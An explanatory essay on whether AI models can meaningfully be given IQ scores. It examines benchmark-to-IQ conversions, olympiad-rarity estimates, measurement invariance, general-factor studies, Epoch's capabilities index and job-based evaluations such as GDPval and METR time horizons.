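Picture puzzles cover only a small part of what AI systems do. Ryan Shea, an engineer and investor, built AI IQ to cover more. In May 2026, according to VentureBeat, the site used 12 benchmarks in four groups:

| Group | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Abstract | ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 |
| Mathematical | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, FrontierMath Tier 4, AIME, ProofBench |
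| Programming | Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-Bench Verified, SciCode |
| Academic | Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt, GPQA Diamond |

Each benchmark has a curve that converts a model's result into an IQ. The results within a group give the group's IQ, and the overall score is the plain average of the four:

IQ = (IQ<sub>abstract</sub> + IQ<sub>maths</sub> + IQ<sub>programming</sub> + IQ<sub>academic</sub>) ÷ 4.

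The site sets lower IQ caps for easier benchmarks and for those whose answers are more likely to have leaked, so a model can't earn a very high IQ from them. A model needs results in at least two groups, and the site lowers its score for missing results so that developers can't gain by leaving out a weak subject. GPT-5.5 came first in May 2026 with about 136, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 132, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had about 131 each.

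These precautions are sensible, and the site may work quite well for comparing models, but calling the result IQ is a problem. Techstrong.ai's *AI benchmarking site maps LLMs on a human IQ scale* notes that Shea designed the curves himself and that the site calls IQ a metaphor.

#### What a curve would need

Suppose a model solves 60% of the problems in a maths benchmark. If the curve equates 60% with an IQ of 140, the model's maths score is 140. If Shea had drawn the curve slightly lower, the same result might convert to 125. Critics quoted by VentureBeat complain that the site doesn't fully disclose how he made or checked the curves. The site shows the curves' shapes but doesn't publish the exact formulas or the underlying data.

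To base a curve on evidence, Shea would have to give the benchmark to many people who had also taken an IQ test. Even this would not work for some benchmarks. FrontierMath contains research-level mathematics, so a lawyer with an IQ of 150 would probably score zero, while a mathematician with an IQ of 135 might solve several problems. Scores on it depend so much on mathematical training that no single curve could convert them into IQs.

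AI IQ's scores also differ from human IQs because AI IQ doesn't convert its average into a rank again, whereas Wechsler's publishers do this with the sum of the subtests. If the four groups correlated at 0.54, like the Hungarian subtests, the average of four scores would have an SD of 12.1 instead of 15. A person who averaged 136 would then be 2.97 SDs above the mean, with an IQ of about 144. But we can't correct AI IQ's scores by adding eight points, because nobody knows how the four groups correlate in people.

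#### Changing the benchmarks

Within weeks, the site had moved from 12 benchmarks in four groups to 18 in five. A change like this can alter a model's IQ even if the model stays the same. If a model averages 136 across four groups and scores 116 in a new fifth one, its IQ falls to 132. A chart of progress that spans several versions of the site would mix changes in the models with changes in the formula, unless Shea recalculated all the older scores.

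New benchmarks are unavoidable because the old ones stop distinguishing better models from worse ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, one of the hardest benchmarks on Shea's list. That score converts to nearly the highest IQ the curve allows, so a much better model would get almost the same IQ. To record further progress, Shea would have to raise the cap or add a harder benchmark, and then decide what IQ a good score on it should convert to.

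His critics face the same problem. In May, one of them objected to AI IQ's high scores by citing ARC-AGI-3, a newer set of small puzzle games on which AI systems were then doing very badly. By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 62.7% on its standard software, and OpenAI reports 99.9% with software that helps the model manage its notes. Adding ARC-AGI-3 in May would have lowered every model's IQ, but by autumn, adding it could have raised Astra's.

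The research group Epoch AI calculates its capabilities index from benchmark results rather than hand-drawn curves. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the index uses item response theory to place models and benchmarks on one scale, as testers do with people and questions. The method estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so a benchmark that even strong models fail is rated as hard. The index can compare models that took different tests, but it has no human norm sample, so a score of 150 doesn't show where a model ranks among people.

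### Counting human equals: "Math-IQ"

Another method starts with something an AI has done and asks how rare a human must be to match it. Canary Institute's *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* applies it to mathematics competitions, because they publish their results. It divides the number of American students who reach each level in a year by the 4.1 million Americans born in a typical year, then converts that rarity into an IQ:

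| Achievement | Students per year | Rarity | "Math-IQ" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifying for the AIME, a selective exam | 7,000 | 1 in 600 | 144 |
| Joining the US Olympiad team | 6 | 1 in 680,000 | 170 |
| Olympiad gold medal | 5 | 1 in 820,000 | 171 |
| Perfect Olympiad score | 0.5 | 1 in 8 million | 177 |

In July 2026, AI systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu, two Chinese companies, got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad under official grading. An American student does so about once every two years, or one in 8.2 million. On the normal curve, that is 5.16 standard deviations above average, which converts to a score of 177 (100 + 15 × 5.16). The Canary Institute concludes that these systems have a Math-IQ of at least 177.

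The conversion is right, but the number used in it is wrong, because it counts the people who got a perfect score and the claim is about everyone who could get one. Most teenagers never train for the Olympiad. Many have no teacher who knows about it, and some who would have done well prefer physics or sports. The calculation treats all of them as if they had competed and failed to get a perfect score.

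We don't know how many of them could have succeeded, but the answer changes the score. The first row below is the Canary Institute's assumption:

| Share of capable students who train and get a perfect score | Capable students per year | Rarity | "Math-IQ" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.5 | 1 in 8.2 million | 177 |
| 1 in 10 | 5 | 1 in 820,000 | 171 |
| 1 in 100 | 50 | 1 in 82,000 | 163 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 500 | 1 in 8,200 | 155 |

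The score for joining the team has an even simpler fault. It depends on the size of the team, which the rules limit to six members per country. If the rules allowed 60, each member would get a Math-IQ of 163 instead of 170, though no student's ability would have changed. The same arithmetic would give the American champion of a sport with only 200 players a score of 187, the expected maximum for the whole country.

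A perfect score shows that an AI can equal the best contestants on that year's six problems, but not how it ranks among everybody who might have entered. It also covers only one subject, whereas an IQ combines several abilities. The results also look inconsistent with those from the other methods. The table converts the gold medal that Google's Gemini Deep Think won in 2025 to an IQ of 171. At the time, the best model on the Mensa test had an IQ of 135.

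### Altman's impression

In February 2025, Sam Altman said that AI seemed to gain about one standard deviation of IQ every year. TechCrunch quotes him as calling this "not scientifically accurate" and "just a vibe or spiritual answer", a caveat that people who repeat the remark often leave out.

His guess was fairly close to some later test results. The best offline score on TrackingAI rose from 116 in April 2025 to 136 in July 2026, or 16 points a year. On the public test, the top score rose 14 points in a year if we use the early April figure of 150, or nine if we use 145. AI IQ shows a faster rise, from about 75 for GPT-4 Turbo in October 2023 to about 135 in early 2026. That is 60 points in 30 months, or 24 a year.

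Despite this agreement, Altman's remark isn't a measurement. He named no test, so he could have claimed support from any of these figures, and the rates range from nine to 24 points a year. IQ points also may not be equal units, so a steady gain in points doesn't necessarily mean that ability is rising steadily.

### Extending the line to 195

To estimate when AI will pass every human, a forecaster can extend one of these lines to 195, the highest IQ we would expect in a population of 8.2 billion. AI IQ's top score was 136 in May 2026, which is 59 points lower. At 24 points a year, the top score would reach 195 about 2.5 years later (59 ÷ 24).

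| Rate | Source of the rate | Passes 160 | Passes 195 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 points a year | AI IQ, 2023–2026 | May 2027 | Late 2028 |
| 15 points a year | Altman's remark | December 2027 | Spring 2030 |
| 9 points a year | TrackingAI's public test, using 145 | January 2029 | Late 2032 |

The three dates for passing 195 are four years apart, although all the lines start from the same score. Any forecast that gives one of these dates without naming the test its rate comes from is suspect.

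None of the instruments can measure a rise all the way to 195. The Mensa test has 35 questions, and a model that answers them all correctly can't improve its score. Scores on AI IQ can go higher only if Shea raises his caps. The comparison with people also becomes weak before 195, because test publishers' norm samples include hardly anyone above 160.

Passing 195 on such a chart also doesn't mean that AI has just overtaken the best humans at any particular task. If AI IQ's score of 136 for GPT-5.5 were a true human rank, about 67 million living people would equal or beat the model. Yet in the same month, an AI system solved a well-known mathematical problem that every expert who tried had failed to solve.

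The bigger problem is that after that date there may be no people to compare the models with. A researcher could in principle check a model's score of 145 by testing enough people, but we expect no living person to match a model that scores well above 195. If one website gave a model 200 and another gave it 210, testing people could not show which was right, and the scores would reflect only how each website had chosen to extend the scale.

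## How to check whether an AI's IQ predicts what it can do

An IQ score is useful because it helps predict other things about a person. A psychologist who learns that a stranger scored 136 can expect a large vocabulary, a good memory for instructions and, with much less confidence, success at work. Psychologists know this from comparing the scores of many thousands of people with what those people did outside the test, not from the test puzzles themselves. A forecaster who gives an AI system an IQ of 136 and expects the same things of it needs similar evidence about AI systems.

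### Measurement invariance

A test has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way in different groups. Suppose a teacher gives arithmetic problems, written in English, to a class of Londoners and a class of newly arrived immigrants. Two pupils who are equally good at arithmetic may get different marks because one struggles with the wording. The test lacks measurement invariance because the marks reflect arithmetic in one class and both arithmetic and English in the other, so the teacher can't use them to compare the two classes.

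Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should stop giving human tests to AI systems, mainly because nobody has shown that this condition holds. They describe a test question with a simple equation:

*X* = *α* + *λξ* + *ε*.

Here *X* is the score on the question and *ξ* is the test-taker's level of the trait. The loading, *λ*, measures how strongly the score depends on the trait, *α* is the expected score of someone with an average level of it, and *ε* covers luck and anything else that affects the score. If a test is invariant, two test-takers with the same level of the trait have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. A weaker condition, metric invariance, requires only that the groups have the same loadings. Metric invariance isn't enough for the forecast, because a different *α* in machines could account for the whole gap between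 a model's score and a person's.

Suppose people's scores on a memory test follow 10 + 3*ξ*, where *ξ* is memory ability in SDs from the average, so a score of 19 means a memory three SDs above average. A language model that has the whole list in its prompt scores 19 whatever its other abilities, so for the model *α* is 19 and *λ* is zero. Its score is the same as a gifted person's but contains no information about the trait.

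Sühr and colleagues checked one question this way, though it came from a personality test, not an IQ test. People rated how far they agreed that they are inventive and find clever ways to do things. Among 470 people, the question's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so the trait accounted for 36% (0.60²) of the variation in answers. The researchers then gave GPT-4 the questionnaire 100 times, with a setting that lets its answers vary. The loading was 0.25, so the trait accounted for only about 6% of the variation. GPT-4 gave the same answer every time to 18 of the 60 questions.

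The experiment covers only one old model, and it treats 100 runs of that model as if they were 100 people, which Sühr and colleagues admit is open to dispute. It shows how to run the check, but we can't infer from it that IQ questions fail in the same way.

They also warn that a model can get a human-looking score by accident. On a five-point personality scale, people's averages are mostly near 3. About half the questions are reversed, so someone who answers "agree a little" to both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet" gets a 4 and a 2, which average 3. A program that always gave that answer would seem to have a normal personality. IQ tests are less vulnerable to this because always choosing the same option won't solve 30 hard puzzles. But a model may solve them in a way that people don't, such as by recalling the answers.

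To check an IQ test properly, a researcher would need many people and many models to answer each question. It isn't obvious which models to include. Sühr and colleagues mention a public leaderboard with about 4,500 models, but many are variants of a few originals. A norm sample drawn from it would be like a human sample made up of a few large families.

Some results already suggest that IQ tests are not invariant. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 scored very differently on the Mensa puzzles depending on whether they were given in pictures or in words. The gap has closed in newer models, which removes one reason for doubt, but a model could do equally well in both forms for reasons unrelated to the trait the tests are meant to measure.

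Test scores can still be useful for comparing models with each other. When researchers rebuilt two well-known image benchmarks with new pictures, the models' accuracy changed but their ranking stayed much the same. Sühr and colleagues accept this as a good reason to keep benchmarks, but add that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data. People and models have very different training, so this finding doesn't justify using test scores to compare them.

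### What a score should go with

Even without a full invariance check, a forecaster can ask whether a model with a high score has the abilities that go with that score in people. This question concerns construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three accounts of what makes a test a valid measure of an ability. On the causal account, the ability must exist inside the test-taker and cause the score. Freiesleben thinks this is too strict for language models, because researchers who study their internal workings have mostly found mechanisms for narrow tasks, such as addition. On the inferential account, the test is valid if evidence supports the conclusions people draw from it. He finds this too vague about what the ability is.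 He prefers the account Cronbach and Meehl proposed in 1955, which defines an ability by its links to other abilities. They called these links a nomological network.

Before designing the test, researchers would write down which abilities they expect to go together. They might predict that a good reasoner can continue number sequences, solve logical puzzles and plan several steps ahead, and tends to have a good working memory. Then they would test all of these. If a model is excellent at sequences but very bad at planning, its score on sequences doesn't measure reasoning in the usual sense. This is easier to check with models than with people, because a model can take a hundred tests in an afternoon without getting tired.

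Freiesleben would start from the network of links that psychologists have already built for people, so that words such as "reasoning" keep their ordinary meaning, though he accepts that the links may differ in machines. Sühr and colleagues would rather define new traits for AI. Both approaches require evidence of the links before anyone uses a score to predict other abilities.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, looked for some of these links and found them weak. They compared models' results on the ARC-AGI puzzles, which many people treat as a test of intelligence, with results on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. The models that did better on the puzzles were often not the ones people preferred. Puzzle scores also didn't match results on tasks such as answering factual questions and extracting names from text. People's preferences are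 an imperfect standard, because voters may like an answer for its tone. Still, the puzzle scores would be little help in choosing a model for office work.

### Evidence that AI has something like g

If models' abilities rise together, one score could still predict much about the rest. In people, this pattern is called *g*. Researchers can apply the same statistics to AI systems by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a subtest.

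By this method, AI seems to have a stronger general factor than people do. Epoch AI compared models' ranks across 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two maths tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks of different types. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) analysed 19 models' results on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, two levels of maths, programming and science. A single factor accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with 40 to 60% in human tests. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac of 591 models and 12 benchmarks, in which one factor accounted for about 66%.

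Ilić and Gignac thought the benchmarks measured what models had learned and found little evidence of fluid intelligence, so they suggested the term "artificial general achievement". Not all such studies find a single factor. *ADELE technical blog* contrasts Ilić and Gignac's result with a 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues, which found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

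### Why the correlations may reflect size and training

Suppose a researcher tests children aged six to sixteen on reading, long jump and mental arithmetic. All three results will correlate strongly, because sixteen-year-olds do better than six-year-olds on all of them. The general factor in these data is mostly age. Among ten-year-olds alone, reading and long jump would barely correlate.

AI models differ in much the same way. Some are thousands of times larger than others and were trained on far more text. If two benchmarks each correlate at 0.80 with the size of the model, they will correlate at 0.64 (0.80 × 0.80) with each other even if nothing else connects them. Epoch AI itself warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. Companies also work at the same time on all the benchmarks they know their customers look at.

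Kearns (2025), in the Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested how much of the correlation between models' results on different tasks comes from model size. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64 across 19 tasks, ranging from tracking shuffled objects to judging statements about sport. Kearns then estimated how well a model of each size should do on each task, subtracted that estimate from the model's actual result, and correlated what was left. The average fell to 0.48.

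Size explains part of the general factor, but a good deal remains, since a correlation of 0.48 is close to the figure for human subtests. Models also differ in the amount and quality of their training data, which could explain some of the remaining correlation, just as schooling would explain some of the correlation among ten-year-olds. The number of factors also depends on the method. A standard analysis of Kearns's data gave one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the variation the tasks share. His own model, which takes size into account, gave two large factors, which explained 41% and 36%.

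The general factor may also be weakening, but the evidence is limited. Krakauer compared earlier and later models on four benchmarks. The leading factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, when companies mostly improved their models by making them larger. It accounted for 64% among models from September 2024 onwards, after OpenAI introduced models trained to reason at length. This fits the idea that developers now improve particular skills separately. But the later group contains only four models. Random scores for four models on four benchmarks would typically produce a leading factor that accounts for about 60% of the variation, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

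### Epoch's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index tries to use this common factor to give each model a single score. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the index combines 39 benchmarks, and that a model's score predicts its individual benchmark results very well. "Claudiness", which Epoch AI named after Anthropic's Claude models, is the largest pattern left in the results once general capability is removed.

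*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out how the index places models and benchmarks on one scale. Besides its difficulty, each benchmark has a slope, which determines how fast scores rise as capability increases. The expected score is

1 ÷ (1 + *e*<sup>−*s*(*C* − *D*)</sup>),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *s* is the slope. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2. A model at 140 would score 50%, one at 150 would score 88% and one at 160 would score 98%. The same ten-point improvement adds 38 percentage points at first and then only ten, so anyone who watched that benchmark alone would think progress had slowed.

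Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test because both aim to measure a broad ability rather than a specific skill. The scores look like IQs because of the scale Epoch AI chose, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On that scale, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, close to Altman's impression of 15 IQ points. If Epoch AI had set the two models at 1,300 and 1,500, the best score would be rising by 140 points a year.

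The index does predict something outside itself, the length of software task that a model can complete. When the index launched, a five-point increase went with roughly a doubling of that length. At 14 points a year, the length would double about every four months. An IQ for AI would need many such links, especially to jobs.

Putting people on the same scale as AI models would be harder. Suppose most adults solve 95% of a set of picture puzzles and 25% of a set of graduate-level science questions, while a model solves 40% of the puzzles and 90% of the science questions. The science questions are harder than the puzzles for the adults but easier for the model. No single ranking of difficulty fits both, so the model has no definite place among the adults.

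### Jagged abilities

Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. A jagged system is far above people on some tasks and below them on others that seem easier. Critics of the idea of an AI IQ pointed to it in 2023. They argued that if AI were moving up a single scale of general intelligence, it should have reached the level of a dog, then a child, then an adult. Instead, programs beat the world chess champion before they could hold a conversation, and chatbots wrote good essays while miscounting the letters in a word. The critics also claimed that AI skills didn't reliably correlate. The benchmark studies have since undermined that claim, but they don't explain why AI gained its skills in such a strange order.

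In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define intelligence as the use of information to achieve goals, and general intelligence as the ability to do this for many goals in many environments. They argue that because there are countless goals and environments, and no neutral way to weight them, any single number for intelligence depends on an arbitrary choice of weights.

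A small example shows how much the weights matter:

| | Maths | Planning | Score if maths counts for 80% | Score if planning counts for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 95 | 40 | 84 | 51 |
| Person | 60 | 75 | 63 | 72 |

The AI system is well ahead under one weighting and well behind under the other. Among people, the choice of weighting matters less because those who are good at maths tend to be fairly good at planning too. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the human pattern "familiar intelligence" and the AI pattern "strange intelligence". They think a high IQ score is evidence of other abilities only in the species whose scores on different abilities correlate in this way.

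They apply the same rule to people who dismiss AI. One absurd mistake reveals a blind spot but doesn't show how capable a system is in general. For example, a tiny change to a photograph can make an image classifier mistake one object for another, and critics often conclude that the program understands nothing. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes this as proof that humans lack intelligence.

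The argument is persuasive against placing an AI at a particular point on the human scale, but weaker against the claim that a newer model is more capable than an older one. If the newer model is better at nearly everything, it scores higher overall under almost any weighting.

Two results from July 2026 show how uneven AI systems' abilities still are. Two systems got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The same month, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a benchmark that uses a complex board game to test whether a system improves with experience, and the first results suggested that AI struggles to do so. A teenager with a perfect Olympiad score would almost certainly get better at a board game by playing it.

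#### Scoring ten abilities separately

One remedy is to report a profile and not a single number. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, took the abilities that psychologists distinguish in people and scored AI models on ten of them. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is their term for an AI that matches a well-educated adult in both breadth and skill. Each ability is worth up to ten points:

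| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's total score suggests that it is a little over halfway to matching an educated adult, but its abilities are very uneven. It gets full marks in mathematics and can't form a lasting memory. An employee who forgot everything overnight would be hard to use in most jobs, even if she were excellent at mathematics. Weighting all abilities equally is as arbitrary as any other weighting, but a reader can ignore the total and look at the scores for the abilities a job needs. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so its scores may not match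 those of current systems.

#### One model, two scores

The software around a model can matter as much as the model. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games, gives no instructions, so players have to work out the rules by trying things. People can solve all of the games. GPT-6 Astra has two scores that date from the same day, 62.7% with the standard software used for every company's models and 99.9% with software that includes OpenAI's own features.

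The lower score is better for comparing companies, and the higher one is closer to what a customer with the right software would get, so neither is the "true" score. Because the score can change this much while the model stays the same, it is not a fixed property of the model in the way IQ is supposed to be a fixed property of a person. A forecaster who quotes a score should also say which software was used.

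### Testing the occupational forecast

We can check the occupational forecast because researchers have given AI systems real work. By mid-2026, the best models scored about 136 on IQ-style tests. Physical scientists average 114, with an SD of about 13, so 136 is 1.69 SDs above their average and higher than about 95% of their scores.

Even a physical scientist who scored 136 wouldn't be expected to do work in the top 5% of the field. With a validity of 0.31, they would be expected to perform about half an SD above average, or around the 70th percentile. The table also implies that packing should be much easier for the AI than physics, because packers average 87, which is 3.8 SDs below the AI's score. But a language model has no hands, so it can't pack boxes by itself, and warehouses still employ people to do it.

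#### Professional tasks and freelance projects

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) tests work in 44 occupations, including accountants, lawyers, nurses and engineers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks from their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a care plan. Other professionals compared the AI's version with a human expert's without knowing which was which. At launch in September, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in 47.6% of comparisons. By December, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

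This is far better evidence about jobs than an IQ score, but it covers only part of a job. Each task includes clear instructions and the necessary files, and the AI doesn't have to find out what the client wants or revise its work after criticism. OpenAI also sells some of the models it tests, though a competitor's model ranked first when the test launched.

The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 complete projects that freelancers had done for pay. They include animation, architecture, game design and data analysis, and the typical project took a person 11.5 hours. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

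AI systems of the same generation did nearly half of one set of professional tasks to an expert's standard, and almost none of another. No single IQ could have predicted both results. They differed because the freelance projects were longer, often involved video or three-dimensional models, and counted as failures if a single file was unusable. AI agents have improved a great deal since then, so the 2.5% result is a poor guide to what they can do now.

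MIT FutureTech, which studies the economics of computing, examined a wider range of ordinary work in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026). It took more than 3,000 text-based tasks from the US government's descriptions of occupations and asked people who do those jobs to judge AI models' answers. On tasks that take a person three or four hours, the researchers estimate that the models' success rate rose from about 50% in mid-2024 to about 65% in the third quarter of 2025. An answer counted as a success if its quality was minimally sufficient, so a higher standard would lower the rate. The study also leaves out work that can't be done in text.

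#### Time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete. It sets each task's length by timing skilled people on it, then gives the same tasks, which are mainly in software, to a model. The model succeeds less often as the tasks get longer. METR fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which is called its 50% time horizon.

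METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reported a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though a later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR estimated a horizon of 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. It considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length.

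A time horizon has a clear unit, unlike an IQ, but people often misread it. A horizon of 16 hours doesn't mean that the AI can replace a worker for two days. It fails half of the tasks of that length, and higher success rates require much shorter tasks. Suppose the horizon for 80% success is a fifth of the horizon for 50%, and the same curve holds throughout:

| Success rate | Length of task |
|---|---|
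| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours |
| 90% | 1.2 hours |
| 99% | 5 minutes |

The last row is the least certain, because a few badly designed tasks could hide a model's true failure rate. Time horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR's tasks mostly have a clear goal that a program can check, so the results may not apply to a job where success depends on a colleague's opinion.

#### Open-ended research

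*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of the claim about scientists. The team gave AI agents using Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers intended for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers who wrote the original papers then judged both results and rejected them. The outcome was similar when the team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 136 on TrackingAI's offline test in the same month.

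Two projects are a very small sample, and conferences like NeurIPS reject most submissions. The original authors may also have favoured their own approach. Even so, a person who scored higher than 95% of scientists and had the agents' engineering skill would be a promising researcher, and these results give no sign that the model is one. It is just as easy to underestimate AI from an IQ score, because nobody would have expected AI's solutions to open mathematical problems from an IQ of 136.

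### Forecasting work without an IQ

A forecast about jobs can start with the tasks in each job instead of an IQ score. An accountant, for example, reconciles ledgers, calls clients about missing receipts and decides which irregularities to report. Testing an AI on ledgers doesn't show whether it can handle the calls. The more closely a test matches the actual task, with the same files, software and standard for acceptable work, the better it predicts whether the AI can do that task.

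The forecaster should then ask how often the AI succeeds and how often the job requires it to. An AI that succeeds four times in five is helpful for writing advertisements, because someone can discard the bad ones, but dangerous for choosing doses of medicine. Small failure rates also matter more when a job has many steps. If each of 20 steps goes right 98% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, the whole job goes right only about 67% of the time.

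Supervision can make up for unreliability, but it costs money. If a person checks every piece of work and redoes the failures, the cost per piece is

*a* + *c* + (1 − *p*)*h*,

where *a* is the cost of running the AI, *c* is the cost of checking, *p* is the share of the work that the AI gets right, and *h* is what it costs a person to do the work from scratch.

Suppose a clerk on $30 an hour takes six minutes to process an invoice, which costs $3, and an AI does it for 10 cents. The cost per invoice, including the clerk's checks and corrections, is:

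| Share the AI gets right | Two minutes to check | Five minutes to check |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2.60 | $4.10 |
| 90% | $1.40 | $2.90 |
| 99% | $1.13 | $2.63 |

If checks are quick, even an AI that is wrong half the time saves the firm money, but if they are slow, one that is right nine times in ten saves almost nothing. The firm could stop checking and pay only 10 cents, but even with the more accurate AI, one invoice in ten would go out wrong. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a wrong invoice costs.
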